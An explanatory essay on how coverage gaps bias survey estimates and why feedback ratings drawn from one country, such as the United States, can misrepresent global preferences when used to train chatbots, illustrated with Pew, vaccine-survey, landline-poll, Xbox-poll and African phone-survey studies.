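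The same gap in coverage had different effects on different questions. An online survey would understate smoking by 0.7 points and overstate binge drinking by 1.4. Among people who had not finished high school, internet users smoked more than non-users, so an online survey would overstate smoking in that group by 3.7 points. A developer therefore can't measure the bias on one question and assume it applies to the rest.

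An online survey of Americans would have missed 15% of its target population. Feedback from one country could miss 90% or more, and the bias would then be almost as large as the difference between that country and everyone else.

### An example: is divorce wrong?

*In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) compared how adults in 25 countries judge nine kinds of behaviour. In the United States, 23% said getting a divorce is morally wrong. The figure was 65% in India, 55% in Nigeria, 45% in Indonesia and 4% in Sweden.

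Suppose the United States is the only covered country and American feedback reflects American opinion perfectly. The table applies the formula to each target, within the 25 countries.

| Target | US share of the target | Say divorce is wrong, other 24 countries | Say divorce is wrong, whole target | Bias of US data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every adult | 10% | 42% | 40% | −17 points |
| Every current AI user | 14% | 36% | 34% | −11 points |
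| Every country equally | 4% | 19% | 19% | +4 points |

The first row weights countries by rounded estimates of their adult populations. The second weights them by the number of people aged 15 to 64 multiplied by the share who use AI. Microsoft lists that share for only 14 of these countries, so the second row uses the Global North average for Japan and Greece, and the Global South average for the other nine without a listed share, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria.

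American data overstate tolerance of divorce if the target is all adults in the 25 countries, and slightly understate it if every country counts equally. Most of this contrast is due to India, which has about two-fifths of those adults. In the 23 countries other than India and the United States, about 23% of adults think divorce is wrong, the same as in the United States. For a developer who has American data and wants to represent all adults, Indians are the most important missing group on this question.

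The figure for AI users is based on the assumption that users in each country think like other adults there, which is probably untrue. Evans and colleagues found that people with less education were more likely to condemn nearly all of the nine behaviours. If AI users are better educated than average, fewer than 34% of them may think divorce is wrong.

The size of the error also depends on whether the target is weighted by users or by use. The averages above imply about 150 million AI users in India and 70 million in the United States. But the United States accounts for 21.6% of Claude use, according to Anthropic, while India's share, the second largest, was 5.8% in Anthropic's figures for November 2025. If the target included only these two countries, 52% of people in it would think divorce wrong when weighted by AI users, compared with 32% when weighted by Claude conversations. Estimates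 of the number of users are also uncertain in some places. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of limited data for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

The 25 countries contain fewer than half of the world's adults, and China is not among them. American opinion on divorce would match that of all the world's adults if only about 9% of people in countries outside the 25 thought divorce was wrong. Some of the measured differences may also come from how the surveys were conducted and worded. Americans mostly answered online, while Indians answered face to face, and the American questionnaire said "morally wrong" where the others said "morally unacceptable".

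The bias varies in size and direction across questions. Only 16% of Americans think drinking alcohol is wrong, compared with 51% of all adults in the 25 countries, a bias of −35 points. But 90% of Americans think it is wrong for married people to have affairs, compared with 78% of all adults, a bias of +12 points. A developer could not correct both biases by making the model generally more conservative or more liberal.

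Using data from a larger country would not necessarily reduce the error either. Data from India alone would overstate opposition to divorce by 25 points among all adults, and by 46 points if every country is counted equally.

These figures are errors in an estimate of public opinion. A model trained on American ratings could have a much smaller bias on divorce than these figures, or a different kind of bias, because ordinary ratings contain little information about people's positions.

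### Why more ratings from the same country do not help

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng works out how the amount and quality of data combine to produce an error. For each person in the target population, let R be 1 if the person's answer is in the data and 0 if not, and let G be the answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If f is the share of the population in the data, the average answer in the data is the population mean of R × G, divided by f.

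Subtracting the true average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It equals their correlation multiplied by both of their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting this gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The first term, ρ, is the correlation between being in the data and answering yes, and Meng treats it as the measure of data quality. It is close to zero in a random sample, because a person's answer does not affect whether the researcher picks them. The second term depends on the quantity of data and shrinks to zero as the data approach the whole population. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers and measures how difficult the problem is. If everyone agreed, σ would be zero and a single answer would be enough. The formula is exact for any set of data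 if the recorded answers are true.

In an invented example, all the ratings come from one country, which has 200 million of the 5 billion adults in the target population, or 4%. In that country 72% say yes to some question, compared with 40% elsewhere. The true average is 41.3%, so the bias is about 31 points (0.96 × 32).

The developer now collects more and more ratings from randomly chosen people in the covered country. The last column shows the margin of error from a standard formula, which covers only sampling error.

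| People rating | Quantity term | Correlation ρ | Actual error | Standard margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 707 | 0.0009 | 31 points | ±0.9 points |
| 1 million | 71 | 0.009 | 31 points | ±0.09 points |
| 100 million | 7.0 | 0.09 | 31 points | ±0.009 points |
| 200 million (everyone) | 4.9 | 0.13 | 31 points | ±0.006 points |

The quantity term falls as the data grow, but the correlation rises just as fast. Every new rating comes from the country where people are more likely to say yes, so being in the data becomes more strongly correlated with saying yes. The error stays at 31 points while the margin of error shrinks almost to nothing. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Pew has also found that larger samples do not fix the bias in online surveys that people choose to join.

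If "yes" meant preferring answer A to answer B, a reward model trained on any of these datasets would score A higher, although most of the target population prefers B. More ratings from the covered country would make the developer more confident in this incorrect ranking without correcting it.

The effective sample size is another measure of the same problem. It is the number of people a simple random sample would need to be as accurate as the data in hand. Weighting also reduces it, by making some answers count for more than others. The typical squared error of a random sample of n people is about σ²/n. In the invented case, σ² is 0.242, the error is about 0.31 and its square is about 0.094, so n is 0.242/0.094, or 2.6. A complete census of 200 million people is therefore about as accurate as a random sample of three people from the whole world.

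The same calculation works for divorce. Surveying every adult in the United States would estimate the opinion of adults across the 25 countries about as accurately as surveying nine of those adults chosen at random. For the opinion of AI users in those countries, it would be about as accurate as surveying 17 of them at random. If every country counted equally, it would be about as accurate as surveying 96 people, each from a country picked at random. The same American data are therefore equivalent to a random sample roughly ten times as large when every country counts equally as when every adult does.

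Much smaller correlations can also be damaging. Meng studied a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and saying so in the survey. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. At a correlation of 0.05, even data from half the population would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400, however large the population.

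Improving data quality enough to cut the correlation by a fifth raises the effective sample size by 56%, because the effective sample size depends on the inverse square of the correlation. A developer cannot calculate the correlation from its own ratings alone, because everyone in them has R = 1. It also needs some information about the people who are missing.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

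Researchers had an unusual chance to measure such errors during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, because the CDC was counting the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the official count of American adults who had received a first dose with estimates from three online surveys.

| Survey | Typical number of answers | How it found people | Overestimate in May 2021 |
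|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Emails and text messages | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post | 4 points |

The smallest survey was by far the most accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The official count was imperfect because states reported some doses late. Even allowing for a 5% error in the count, the Facebook survey was 14 to 20 percentage points too high. Bradley and colleagues calculated that by April the survey's quarter of a million weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10.

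Coverage was part of the problem. The Facebook survey could reach only Facebook users, and the Census Bureau had an email address or mobile number for about 81% of households. Ipsos drew its panel from postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people without internet at home. In one wave, 21 of its 995 respondents were from this group, and leaving them out would have raised the vaccination estimate by half a point. Nonresponse probably mattered too, and the calculation cannot separate its effect from that of coverage.

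All three surveys weighted their answers. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not by education or race, and even after weighting, people without a college degree were nearly 20 points short of their share of the population. The missing weights can't explain the whole error, because the Census survey did weight by education and race and was still more than 10 points too high. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos data using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high at that time. The way Ipsos recruited people evidently mattered more than this difference in weighting.

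A small sample does not guarantee accuracy. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure.

A biased survey can also get comparisons wrong. The team behind the Facebook survey had said that its purpose was to compare places, periods and groups, and had advised caution about its overall figures. But both big surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. In March 2021 their rankings of the states agreed only weakly with the official ones, with rank correlations of 0.31 for Facebook and 0.26 for the Census survey, where 1 is perfect agreement. By May these had risen to 0.78 and 0.74. A developer that uses one country's ratings only to track whether its model is improving could be similarly misled if a change pleases users there but annoys people elsewhere.

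The two big surveys at least included people from every American state, and Bradley and colleagues could measure the surveys' errors because there was an official count of vaccinations. There is no official count of which chatbot answers people in Kenya would prefer.

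## When has weighting repaired coverage gaps in surveys?

Survey researchers can test weighting when they already know the answer it should give. They can remove people from a complete survey and try to recover the full result from the rest, or compare a weighted survey with official figures. In such tests, weighting has sometimes removed nearly all of the bias and sometimes less than a third, and on a few questions it made the estimate worse.

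### How the methods work

Weighting makes some people's answers count for more than others'. In an invented survey, 1,000 adults answer a yes-or-no question, but the sample has too many young people and graduates. Age and education divide the sample into four strata, or groups of people who share these traits.

| Stratum | People in the sample | Share of the population | Weight | Say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
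| Under 50, degree | 400 | 20% | 0.5 | 30% |
| Under 50, no degree | 300 | 30% | 1.0 | 40% |
| 50 or over, degree | 200 | 15% | 0.75 | 50% |
| 50 or over, no degree | 100 | 35% | 3.5 | 70% |

Without weights, 41% of the sample say yes. Post-stratification weights each person by the stratum's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Older people without a degree make up 35% of the population but only 10% of the sample, so each of their answers counts 3.5 times. The weighted estimate is

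(0.20 × 30%) + (0.30 × 40%) + (0.15 × 50%) + (0.35 × 70%) = 50%

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, here 1,000²/1,737.5, or about 576.

Post-stratification requires the population share of every combination of traits. Sometimes researchers have only separate totals, for instance that half of adults are 50 or over and that 65% have no degree. Raking adjusts the weights to match these totals one after another. The researcher first scales each of the two age groups to half of the sample. Graduates then make up 62% of the weighted sample instead of 35%, so the researcher scales the education groups. That shifts the age groups to 53% and 47%, so the researcher adjusts age again. After a few rounds both sets of totals fit, and the estimate settles at 49.5%. It is below 50% because raking puts older people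 without a degree at 30% of the population, when they are really 35%.

Regression calibration begins with an equation that predicts a person's answer from their traits. Fitted to this sample, the equation adds 23.6 percentage points for being 50 or over and 12.8 points for having no degree. The general formula is

corrected estimate = sample estimate + Σ b × (population share − sample share)

where b is the number of points the equation adds for a trait, and Σ means adding up over all the traits. The sample is 20 points short of older people and 25 points short of people without a degree, so the corrected estimate is 41 + (0.20 × 23.6) + (0.25 × 12.8), or 48.9%. This is about a point too low because the equation assumes that education makes the same difference at every age. In the table it makes a difference of 10 points among younger people and 20 among older ones. Researchers can convert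 the calculation into a weight for each person and use the same weights for every question in the survey.

Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) helps most when some strata are very small. Suppose the survey had reached only four older people without a degree, and all four had said yes. Post-stratification would then put that whole stratum at 100%. MRP estimates each stratum partly from the others. Older graduates say yes 20 points more often than younger graduates, so adding 20 points to the 40% among younger people without a degree gives a prediction of 60%. The model then takes a weighted average of this prediction and the four actual answers. If strata typically differ from such predictions by about 10 points, the four answers get one-seventh of the weight, and the estimate is about 66%. A hundred answers would get about four-fifths. Finally, MRP averages the strata by their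 population shares, as post-stratification does. Its drawback is that it requires a separate model for every question.

The tests below also use propensity weighting and matching. Propensity weighting estimates each person's chance of being in the data and weights them by its inverse, so a person with a one-in-four chance counts four times. Researchers need data on missing people as well as respondents to estimate those chances. Matching starts from a second dataset that resembles the population, picks the most similar survey respondent for each person in it, and discards the remaining respondents.

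All of these methods correct the mix of people in the data. An error remains if the missing people in a stratum would answer differently from the covered ones. The coverage bias formula applies within each stratum, so the bias left after post-stratification is

remaining bias = Σ P × W × (C − M)

P is the stratum's share of the target population, W is the missing share of that stratum, and C and M are the average answers of its covered and missing members. In the invented survey, if half of the older people without a degree had no chance to take part, and 80% of them would have said yes compared with 70% of those covered, the estimate would be too low by 0.35 × 0.5 × 10, or 1.75 points. Weights based on age and education could not reduce that error, however large the sample.

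### Michigan without its offline households

Dever, Rafferty and Valliant (2008), in *Internet Surveys*, took a 2003 telephone survey of 3,532 adults in Michigan and removed everyone without internet at home, about a third. They then tried to recover the full survey's results from the rest. Everyone had answered by telephone, so the test isolates coverage error from the other problems of online surveys.

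The households they removed were older and poorer than the rest. Only 36% of people aged 65 and over had internet at home, compared with 41% of people with family incomes below $20,000 and 92% of people with family incomes of $75,000 or more. Diabetes was also more common among adults without home internet (12.7%) than among those with it (5.5%).

The researchers used regression calibration with three sets of traits and compared the results on 25 yes-or-no health measures. When they weighted by age alone, 21 of the 25 estimates still differed significantly from the full survey at the 5% level. After they added race, gender and Hispanic origin, four of these no longer did. The third set had seven traits: age, race and ethnicity, gender, education, employment, marital status, and whether children lived in the household. With these, one estimate differed at the 5% level and four more at the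 looser 10% level. The table shows five of the 25 measures.

| Share of adults | Internet homes only | Weighted by age | Weighted by seven traits | Full survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In good to excellent health | 89.8% | 88.8% | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Physically active in the past month | 82.6% | 82.9% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Have diabetes | 5.5% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| Smoke | 23.0% | 21.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
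| Take medicine for diagnosed high blood pressure | 74.1% | 77.7% | 79.2% | 74.6% |

Age weights moved the smoking estimate in the wrong direction, probably because they gave more influence to older people, who smoke less. Weights that included education, employment and family brought the estimate within half a point of the full survey. For blood pressure medicine, the unweighted estimate from the internet homes happened to be almost right, and the seven-trait weights pushed it 4.6 points too high. A researcher with only the internet homes could not have known that weighting had improved one estimate and worsened the other.

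Dever and colleagues state that their method requires the same equation to link traits to answers among people the survey covers and those it misses. For example, if 70-year-old retired graduates are equally likely to exercise whether or not they have internet access, researchers can learn the equation from internet users alone. If the equation differs between the two groups, researchers need a sample from each.

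In Michigan, the researchers had data on people with and without home internet, so they could compare the two groups. After accounting for eight traits, including income, they found significant differences at the 5% level on only three of the 25 measures: physical activity, high cholesterol and smoking. Income and age were the traits most closely tied to home internet, but the researchers had to leave income out of the weights because it was missing from 22.7% of the records in the government survey that supplied their population totals.

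A difference can exist without being statistically significant. Weighting by seven traits instead of by age raised the standard error of the general health estimate from 0.7 to 1.0 points, which makes any remaining bias harder to detect. The full survey was also an imperfect standard because its response rate was about 50%. Dever and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-controlled samples of internet users and exclude surveys that people volunteer for.

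### How landline polls drifted off target

American pollsters faced a growing coverage gap in the 2000s as people gave up landlines and kept only a mobile. Pew Research Center's *The Cell Phone Challenge to Survey Research* reported that 51% of mobile-only adults favoured allowing gay marriage, compared with 39% of people with both kinds of phone and 33% of those with only a landline. Across 46 questions, mobile-only people differed from landline respondents by an average of 7.8 points, according to Pew figures published by MediaPost. Yet adding them to the weighted landline sample changed the results by an average of 0.7 points, and never by more than 2.

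Weighting seemed to have solved the problem, but the coverage gap was small to begin with. Mobile-only adults were then roughly 12% of the population, so even without weighting, the coverage bias formula gives an average error of only about 0.9 points (0.12 × 7.8).

By the second half of 2009, 23% of US adults had only a mobile phone. In *Assessing the Cell Phone Challenge to Survey Research in 2010*, Christian, Keeter and colleagues (2010) compared Pew's landline samples with samples that included mobile phones. They weighted both by raking to match the population on gender, age, education, race and ethnicity, region and population density. The two still differed by three points or more on 29 of 72 questions. Desktop computer ownership was 65% in the landline sample and 58% in the combined sample, and support for legalising marijuana was 37% and 41% respectively.

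Adding only the mobile-only people to the landline sample changed the average result by 0.7 points in 2006 and 1.6 points in 2010, while their share of the population about doubled. The questions differed between the two years, but the trend fits the formula, in which the remaining bias grows in proportion to the share of people missing if weights leave the difference between covered and missing people unchanged.

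A combined sample can be wrong too, so the researchers compared both samples' estimates on four questions with government figures. The government figure for married adults was 55.1%, compared with 61% in the landline sample and 52% in the combined sample. The combined sample was also closer on home ownership and employment, but the landline sample was closer on health insurance.

Correct weights can still give a wrong answer, for example about marriage. People under 30 made up 7% of the typical landline sample and 22% of the population, so each young respondent had to count for about three. But a young adult who still has a landline may have a settled household or live with parents. Tripling that person's weight corrects the share of young people without representing those who rent a flat and own only a mobile. Langer Research (2010) notes a similar pattern in health surveys, where even among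 18- to 29-year-olds, mobile-only people reported more risky behaviour than others.

The same weights worked for a question on gay marriage. In a Pew survey of August 2009, 46% of mobile-only people were in favour, but the landline and combined samples both gave 39%. The phone groups differed on this question mostly because of age, which the weights included.

The remaining errors mattered in elections. Pew Research Center's *Cell Phones and Election Polls* (2010) found that relying on landlines alone shifted the margin between the parties by four to six points towards the Republicans in three of four polls that year, and made no difference in the fourth. Pew Research Center's *Republican Vote Share Bigger in Landline-Only Surveys* (2010) found an average shift of 5.1 points among likely voters that autumn, compared with 2.4 in 2008. In Pew's last poll before the vote, Republicans led by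 12 points in the landline sample and by 6 in the combined landline and cell phone sample. When Pew published its analysis three weeks after the election, they led the vote count by about 7 points.

People without a landline accounted for only part of that shift. Averaged over the autumn polls, the Republican lead was 12.7 points in the landline sample, 9.5 after Pew added mobile-only voters, and 7.6 after it also added voters with both kinds of phone whom it had reached on their mobiles. A landline poll could have reached this last group, but they leaned less Republican than the voters with both phones who answered their landlines, so the landline sample did not represent them well. A chatbot's feedback could have the same weakness within a covered country if some kinds of users have access but almost never rate an answer.

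### Samples of volunteers

Most users who rate a chatbot's answers choose to do so, which makes them more like volunteers in an online survey than a random sample. Market research companies sell "opt-in" samples of such volunteers, who sign up for a panel or click on a survey. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018), Mercer, Lau and Kennedy of Pew tested how well weighting corrects such samples.

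Researchers bought more than 30,000 interviews from three companies in the summer of 2016. The questionnaire included 24 questions whose answers they knew from high-quality government surveys. They then drew thousands of smaller samples, of 2,000 to 8,000 people, and applied raking, matching and propensity weighting, alone and in combination. They tested each method with two sets of traits. One contained only basic demographics (age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region), and the other added voter registration, party, ideology and whether the person was an evangelical Christian.

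The average bias was 8.4 points before weighting. The best combination of weighting variables and method removed about 30% of it, and none brought it below 6 points. Weighting on political traits as well as demographics cut the average bias by 1.4 points more than weighting on demographics alone. The most complicated statistical method never beat simple raking by more than 0.3 points.

The political traits helped most with questions about politics. On measures of political engagement, the unweighted samples were off by 22.3 points on average. Demographic weights reduced the error by 2.9 points, and the larger set of traits reduced it by 11.7, to 10.6. On personal finance, the extra traits made the estimates slightly worse. Support for the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, fell from 51% to 46% when the researchers added political traits to the demographic weights. They had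 no official figure for that question, so they couldn't tell which result was more accurate.

Larger samples did little to improve accuracy. With raking on all the traits, going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews narrowed the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias was 6.3 points at both sizes.

Mercer and Lau (2023) later reached a similar conclusion at Pew. In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, they compared three opt-in samples and three randomly recruited panels against 28 known figures. After weighting, the average error was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the panels. Errors were largest among young adults and Hispanic adults, and Mercer and Lau suspected that many came from people who gave false answers to finish quickly or collect a reward. Weighting cannot correct false answers, and it may give a large weight to a careless respondent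 who claims to belong to a rare group.

### The Xbox election poll

Weighting had its strongest success with an even more unusual sample. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, ran an opt-in poll on Microsoft's Xbox game consoles during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. About 346,000 people took part, many of them more than once. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and 65% of participants were aged 18 to 29, compared with 19% of voters. The unweighted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

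The researchers asked each participant for their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in the previous presidential election. Combining these categories gave 176,256 strata. Even this sample was too small to fill them all, so post-stratification alone would not have worked. MRP let the researchers estimate support for Obama in a stratum with few participants, such as older women with a certain education in a small state, from people who shared some of those traits. They took the size of each stratum from 2008 exit polls. After this adjustment, their estimates were similar to those of leading analysts who had combined hundreds of conventional polls.

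Most American voters could not take part because they did not use an Xbox. The missing share, W, was close to 1, as it would be for a developer that collects data in one small country and serves customers worldwide. The adjusted estimates were still accurate, so the difference between covered and missing people after adjustment must have been small. Adjusting for party and previous vote probably explains this. A 25-year-old gamer and a 70-year-old retired teacher who both voted for Obama in 2008 and call themselves Democrats would probably both vote for him again in 2012, even if they have little else in common.

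Sample size also mattered, though in a different way from the Pew samples. It did not remove the bias by itself, but with 346,000 participants, the 7% who were women numbered about 24,000, enough to estimate how women's votes varied with age, party and state.

This case covers one question about one election, and decades of earlier research had shown which traits predict an American's vote. Mercer and Lau used a single set of weights for 28 figures on many subjects, which is harder. A developer correcting ratings on every kind of chatbot conversation would face a task more like theirs.

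### Phone surveys in four African countries

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Bank supported telephone surveys in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. Interviewers called households from recent large face-to-face surveys, so researchers knew the education, spending and possessions of the households that the phone surveys missed. Ambel, McGee and Tsegay (2021) used this information in *Reducing Bias in Phone Survey Samples* to test several kinds of weights.

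Interviewers had a phone number for 99% of the original households in Nigeria, 79% in Ethiopia, and 73% in both Malawi and Uganda. Some households without a phone had given the number of a neighbour or friend. Not everyone answered, and in all four countries the households that completed an interview were richer and better educated than the rest.

The researchers used propensity weighting for Ethiopia, Malawi and Uganda. They sorted households into ten groups by their estimated chance of responding, gave every household in a group the same adjustment, and trimmed the most extreme weights. These steps keep a few unusual households from dominating the results. The table shows the adjustment's effect in Ethiopia.

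| Households in Ethiopia | Phone survey before adjustment | Phone survey after adjustment | Face-to-face survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of household can read and write | 65.2% | 53.6% | 52.0% |
| Someone has a financial account | 63.4% | 54.5% | 45.7% |
| Have electricity | 71.1% | 63.3% | 55.9% |
| Own a mobile phone | 80.0% | 73.6% | 55.3% |

The adjustment almost eliminated the error on literacy, which is closely related to the education of the household head, one of the traits in the model. It removed about half of the error on financial accounts and electricity, which the model did not include. It reduced the error least for phone ownership, which largely determined who could take part. In rural Ethiopia, the estimate fell only from 66.8% to 64.3%, while the true figure was 40.3%. Estimates of any opinion or experience that depends on having a phone would keep much of their bias.

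In Nigeria, the researchers calibrated the weights to match the face-to-face survey, and afterwards found no significant difference on any characteristic they checked. This is limited evidence that weighting repairs coverage gaps. Nearly every Nigerian household had supplied a phone number, so there was almost no coverage gap, and the adjustment mostly corrected for nonresponse. Some of the characteristics also matched by design, because the researchers had used them to build the weights.

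Weights that correct coverage gaps among households may not correct them among individuals. The phone surveys usually interviewed one person per household, and in 74% to 83% of cases that person was the head. In *Representativeness of individual-level data in COVID-19 phone surveys*, Brubaker, Kilic and Wollburg (2021) compared these respondents with all people aged 15 and over. They also built a second set of weights based on each adult's chance of being the respondent. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between women's share of respondents and their share of adults.

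| Weights | Ethiopia | Malawi | Nigeria | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.2 | −14.3 | −24.3 | −3.5 |
| Household | −24.2 | −11.8 | −26.3 | −3.6 |
| Individual | −14.6 | +3.5 | −6.8 | +3.9 |

In Ethiopia, household weights made the shortage of women in the survey data much worse, and individual weights only brought it back to its unweighted level. In Nigeria, individual weights removed most of the shortage. In Uganda, they overcorrected, leaving too many women.

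Employment is a tougher test of weighting, because the interviewers asked about current work during the phone survey. In Malawi and Nigeria, they asked one person about every adult in the household, so Brubaker and colleagues could compare the respondents with everyone else. In Malawi, 61% of adults had worked in the past week. The respondents' figure was 20 points too high with household weights and 15 points too high with individual weights. In Nigeria, the error fell from 12 points to 5. The individual weights also widened the margins of error, and most differences across the four countries remained significant.

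The researchers concluded that future surveys should choose a random adult from each household, because weights could not make up for interviewing mostly household heads. In *Six Years of High-Frequency Phone Surveys*, Gourlay, Ambel and colleagues also find that better survey design can reduce these biases, though it makes interviews longer and harder to organise.

### Conditions for a successful repair

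Weighting repairs a coverage gap only if the traits it uses are related both to who is missing and to how people answer. If graduates and non-graduates answer a question alike, correcting the share of graduates leaves the average unchanged and only reduces the effective sample size. If education affects the answer but the sample already has the right share of graduates, there is nothing to correct. The useful traits therefore depend on the question. In Pew's landline polls, weighting by age was enough to correct estimates of views on gay marriage, but not of how many people were married.

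Researchers must also know those traits for every respondent and for the whole population. Government surveys supply totals for age and education, but none in the United States measures party, ideology or religious affiliation. Mercer and colleagues had to build an artificial population from several surveys and use a statistical model to fill in the answers each one lacked. For chatbot feedback, the closest equivalent to a previous vote might be a person's earlier choices between similar answers, which no census records.

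For weighting to work, covered and missing people with the same traits have to answer alike, and the covered people's data can't show whether they do. Researchers in Michigan and the four African countries could check only because an earlier or fuller survey had reached the missing people. Pew could check its landline polls because it had begun calling mobiles as well. Without such a comparison, researchers can't tell a weighted estimate that is nearly right from one that is 5 points off. The error also grows with the share of people missing. If covered and missing people with the same traits differ by 5 points, the weighted estimate will be off by 0.6 points when the survey misses 12% of the population and by 4.5 points when it misses 90%.

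Finally, weighting requires data from at least a few people in every group that matters. The Michigan sample contained some poor and elderly internet users, and the Xbox sample contained some older women, so the researchers could give these people's answers more weight. If all the feedback comes from one country, a developer has no answers from other countries to weight.

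## Why does weighting fail when whole countries are missing?

If all the feedback comes from the United States, the sample includes no Kenyans of any age or education level, so post-stratification would have to divide their population share by a sample share of zero. Raking also fails because it can only reweight existing answers, and there are none from Kenyans.

A formula shows what is missing. Let m(x,c) be the average answer of people with traits x in country c, and let p(x,c) be those people's share of the target population. The global average is

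T = Σ p(x,c) × m(x,c)

where the sum runs over every combination of traits and country. Censuses supply p for most of the world. The feedback supplies m for one country only.

A developer can still compute weights by leaving country out of the strata and weighting by, say, age and education alone. American graduates then stand in for graduates everywhere. This assumes there is no country effect, meaning no difference in answers between people from two countries who have the same measured traits. A developer with feedback from only one country can't test that assumption.

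### Two worlds with the same feedback

In an invented example, the home country has 10% of the target population and supplies all the feedback. Users there choose between answers A and B. The table gives the share of people who prefer A in the home country and, for two possible worlds, the share who prefer it in the rest of the population.

| | Home country | Elsewhere, world 1 | Elsewhere, world 2 |
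|---|---|---|---|
| Have a degree | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Graduates who prefer A | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Non-graduates who prefer A | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Everyone who prefers A | 58% | 53% | 33% |

In world 1, preference depends only on education, and 53.5% of the target population prefers A. In world 2, people in other countries are 20 points less likely to prefer A than people in the home country with the same education, so only 35.5% of the target population prefers A and most people prefer B.

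The developer has the home country's choices and can look up how many people elsewhere have a degree. Both are the same in the two worlds. Graduates are 17.5% of the target population, so weighting by education gives

(0.175 × 70%) + (0.825 × 50%) = 53.5%

That is exactly right in world 1 and 18 points too high in world 2. A more sophisticated method with the same inputs would also give the same estimate for both worlds, so it would be wrong in at least one.

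Weighting can even make the estimate worse. Suppose people elsewhere were 20 points more likely to prefer A than people at home with the same education. The true figure would be 71.5%, so the unweighted 58% would be 13.5 points too low and the weighted 53.5% would be 18 points too low.

Statisticians call this a failure of identification. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define a quantity as identifiable if any two models that fit the researcher's assumptions and produce the same data also give it the same value. Worlds 1 and 2 produce the same feedback but have different global averages. This would be true even if the developer had a choice from every adult in the home country.

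### When could one country stand in for others?

Researchers face a similar problem when they run an experiment in one place and want to predict its effect in another. They usually rely on two conditions, which Huang (2024) describes in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*. The first is that participants respond like non-participants with the same measured traits. The second, called overlap, is that everyone in the target population, whatever their measured traits, had some chance of being in the data.

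Huang's example is an experiment in Northern Uganda that gave cash grants to young adults. Those who received a grant did 337 more hours of vocational training than those who did not. Weighting the participants to resemble the rest of the region in traits such as age, gender, education and possessions cut the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had filled in a grant application and passed a screening, and many people in the region would never have done either. If a person's initiative changes what they do with the money, the weighted figure is still wrong. Measuring initiative would not help, because the experiment contains nobody who lacks it. Similarly, recording each user's nationality does not help a developer whose users all have the same nationality.

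Huang notes that researchers often respond by narrowing the target population to people like those in the experiment. Their answer is then sound, but it no longer covers the population they first asked about. A developer could likewise say that its model reflects the preferences of American users, but that doesn't help a company that wants to know what users in Jakarta prefer.

A missing country breaks the overlap condition only if country is one of the traits that matter. In the Xbox poll, owning a console probably had little to do with a person's vote after adjusting for party and previous vote. If a person's country had equally little to do with which answer they prefer, a developer could leave it out of the weighting and would need overlap only on the remaining traits.

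Pearl and Bareinboim offer a way to state such assumptions precisely. In their example, researchers want to apply the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older on average. The natural approach is to post-stratify the Los Angeles results by age, which is valid only if people of the same age respond the same way in both cities.

To show where two places may differ, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and effects and add an extra arrow into each variable that may work differently in one of them. If that place is New York, an arrow into age means New Yorkers are older, which weighting can handle. An arrow straight into the outcome means New Yorkers may respond differently from people of the same age in the other place, and then weighting by age is not enough. Leaving an arrow out assumes that the variable works the same way in both places, and researchers need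 outside knowledge to justify that assumption. Pearl and Bareinboim designed the method for experiments, but they say it can also help carry statistical findings from one population to another.

For chatbot ratings, the arrow from country to preference causes the problem. A developer could remove it by measuring every factor through which country affects preference. Suppose people in two countries differ over divorce only because one country is more religious. If the home country has people at every level of religiosity, weighting by religiosity would solve the problem. But a country's divorce law applies to everybody who lives there, so the home data can't show how opinions change under a different law. Huang describes the same obstacle for any feature of the setting that is constant across a sample.

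The same trait can also mean different things in different places. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers know people's language skills but not their ages, and only age affects the outcome. If New Yorkers acquire those skills younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skills will usually differ in age, so matching them on skills would mislead. University degrees pose the same problem across countries. Graduates are a broad group in a country where 40% of adults have a degree, but they may come mostly from rich families in a country where 5% do. Weighting would treat the two groups as alike.

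If Kenya is missing from the data, a developer in the United States can still get some evidence about it by collecting ratings from immigrants who grew up there. But people who emigrate may differ from those who stay, and years in a new country may change their views. A rule that admits only a country's own nationals, like the US order on Fable 5 in June 2026, would also exclude most recent immigrants.

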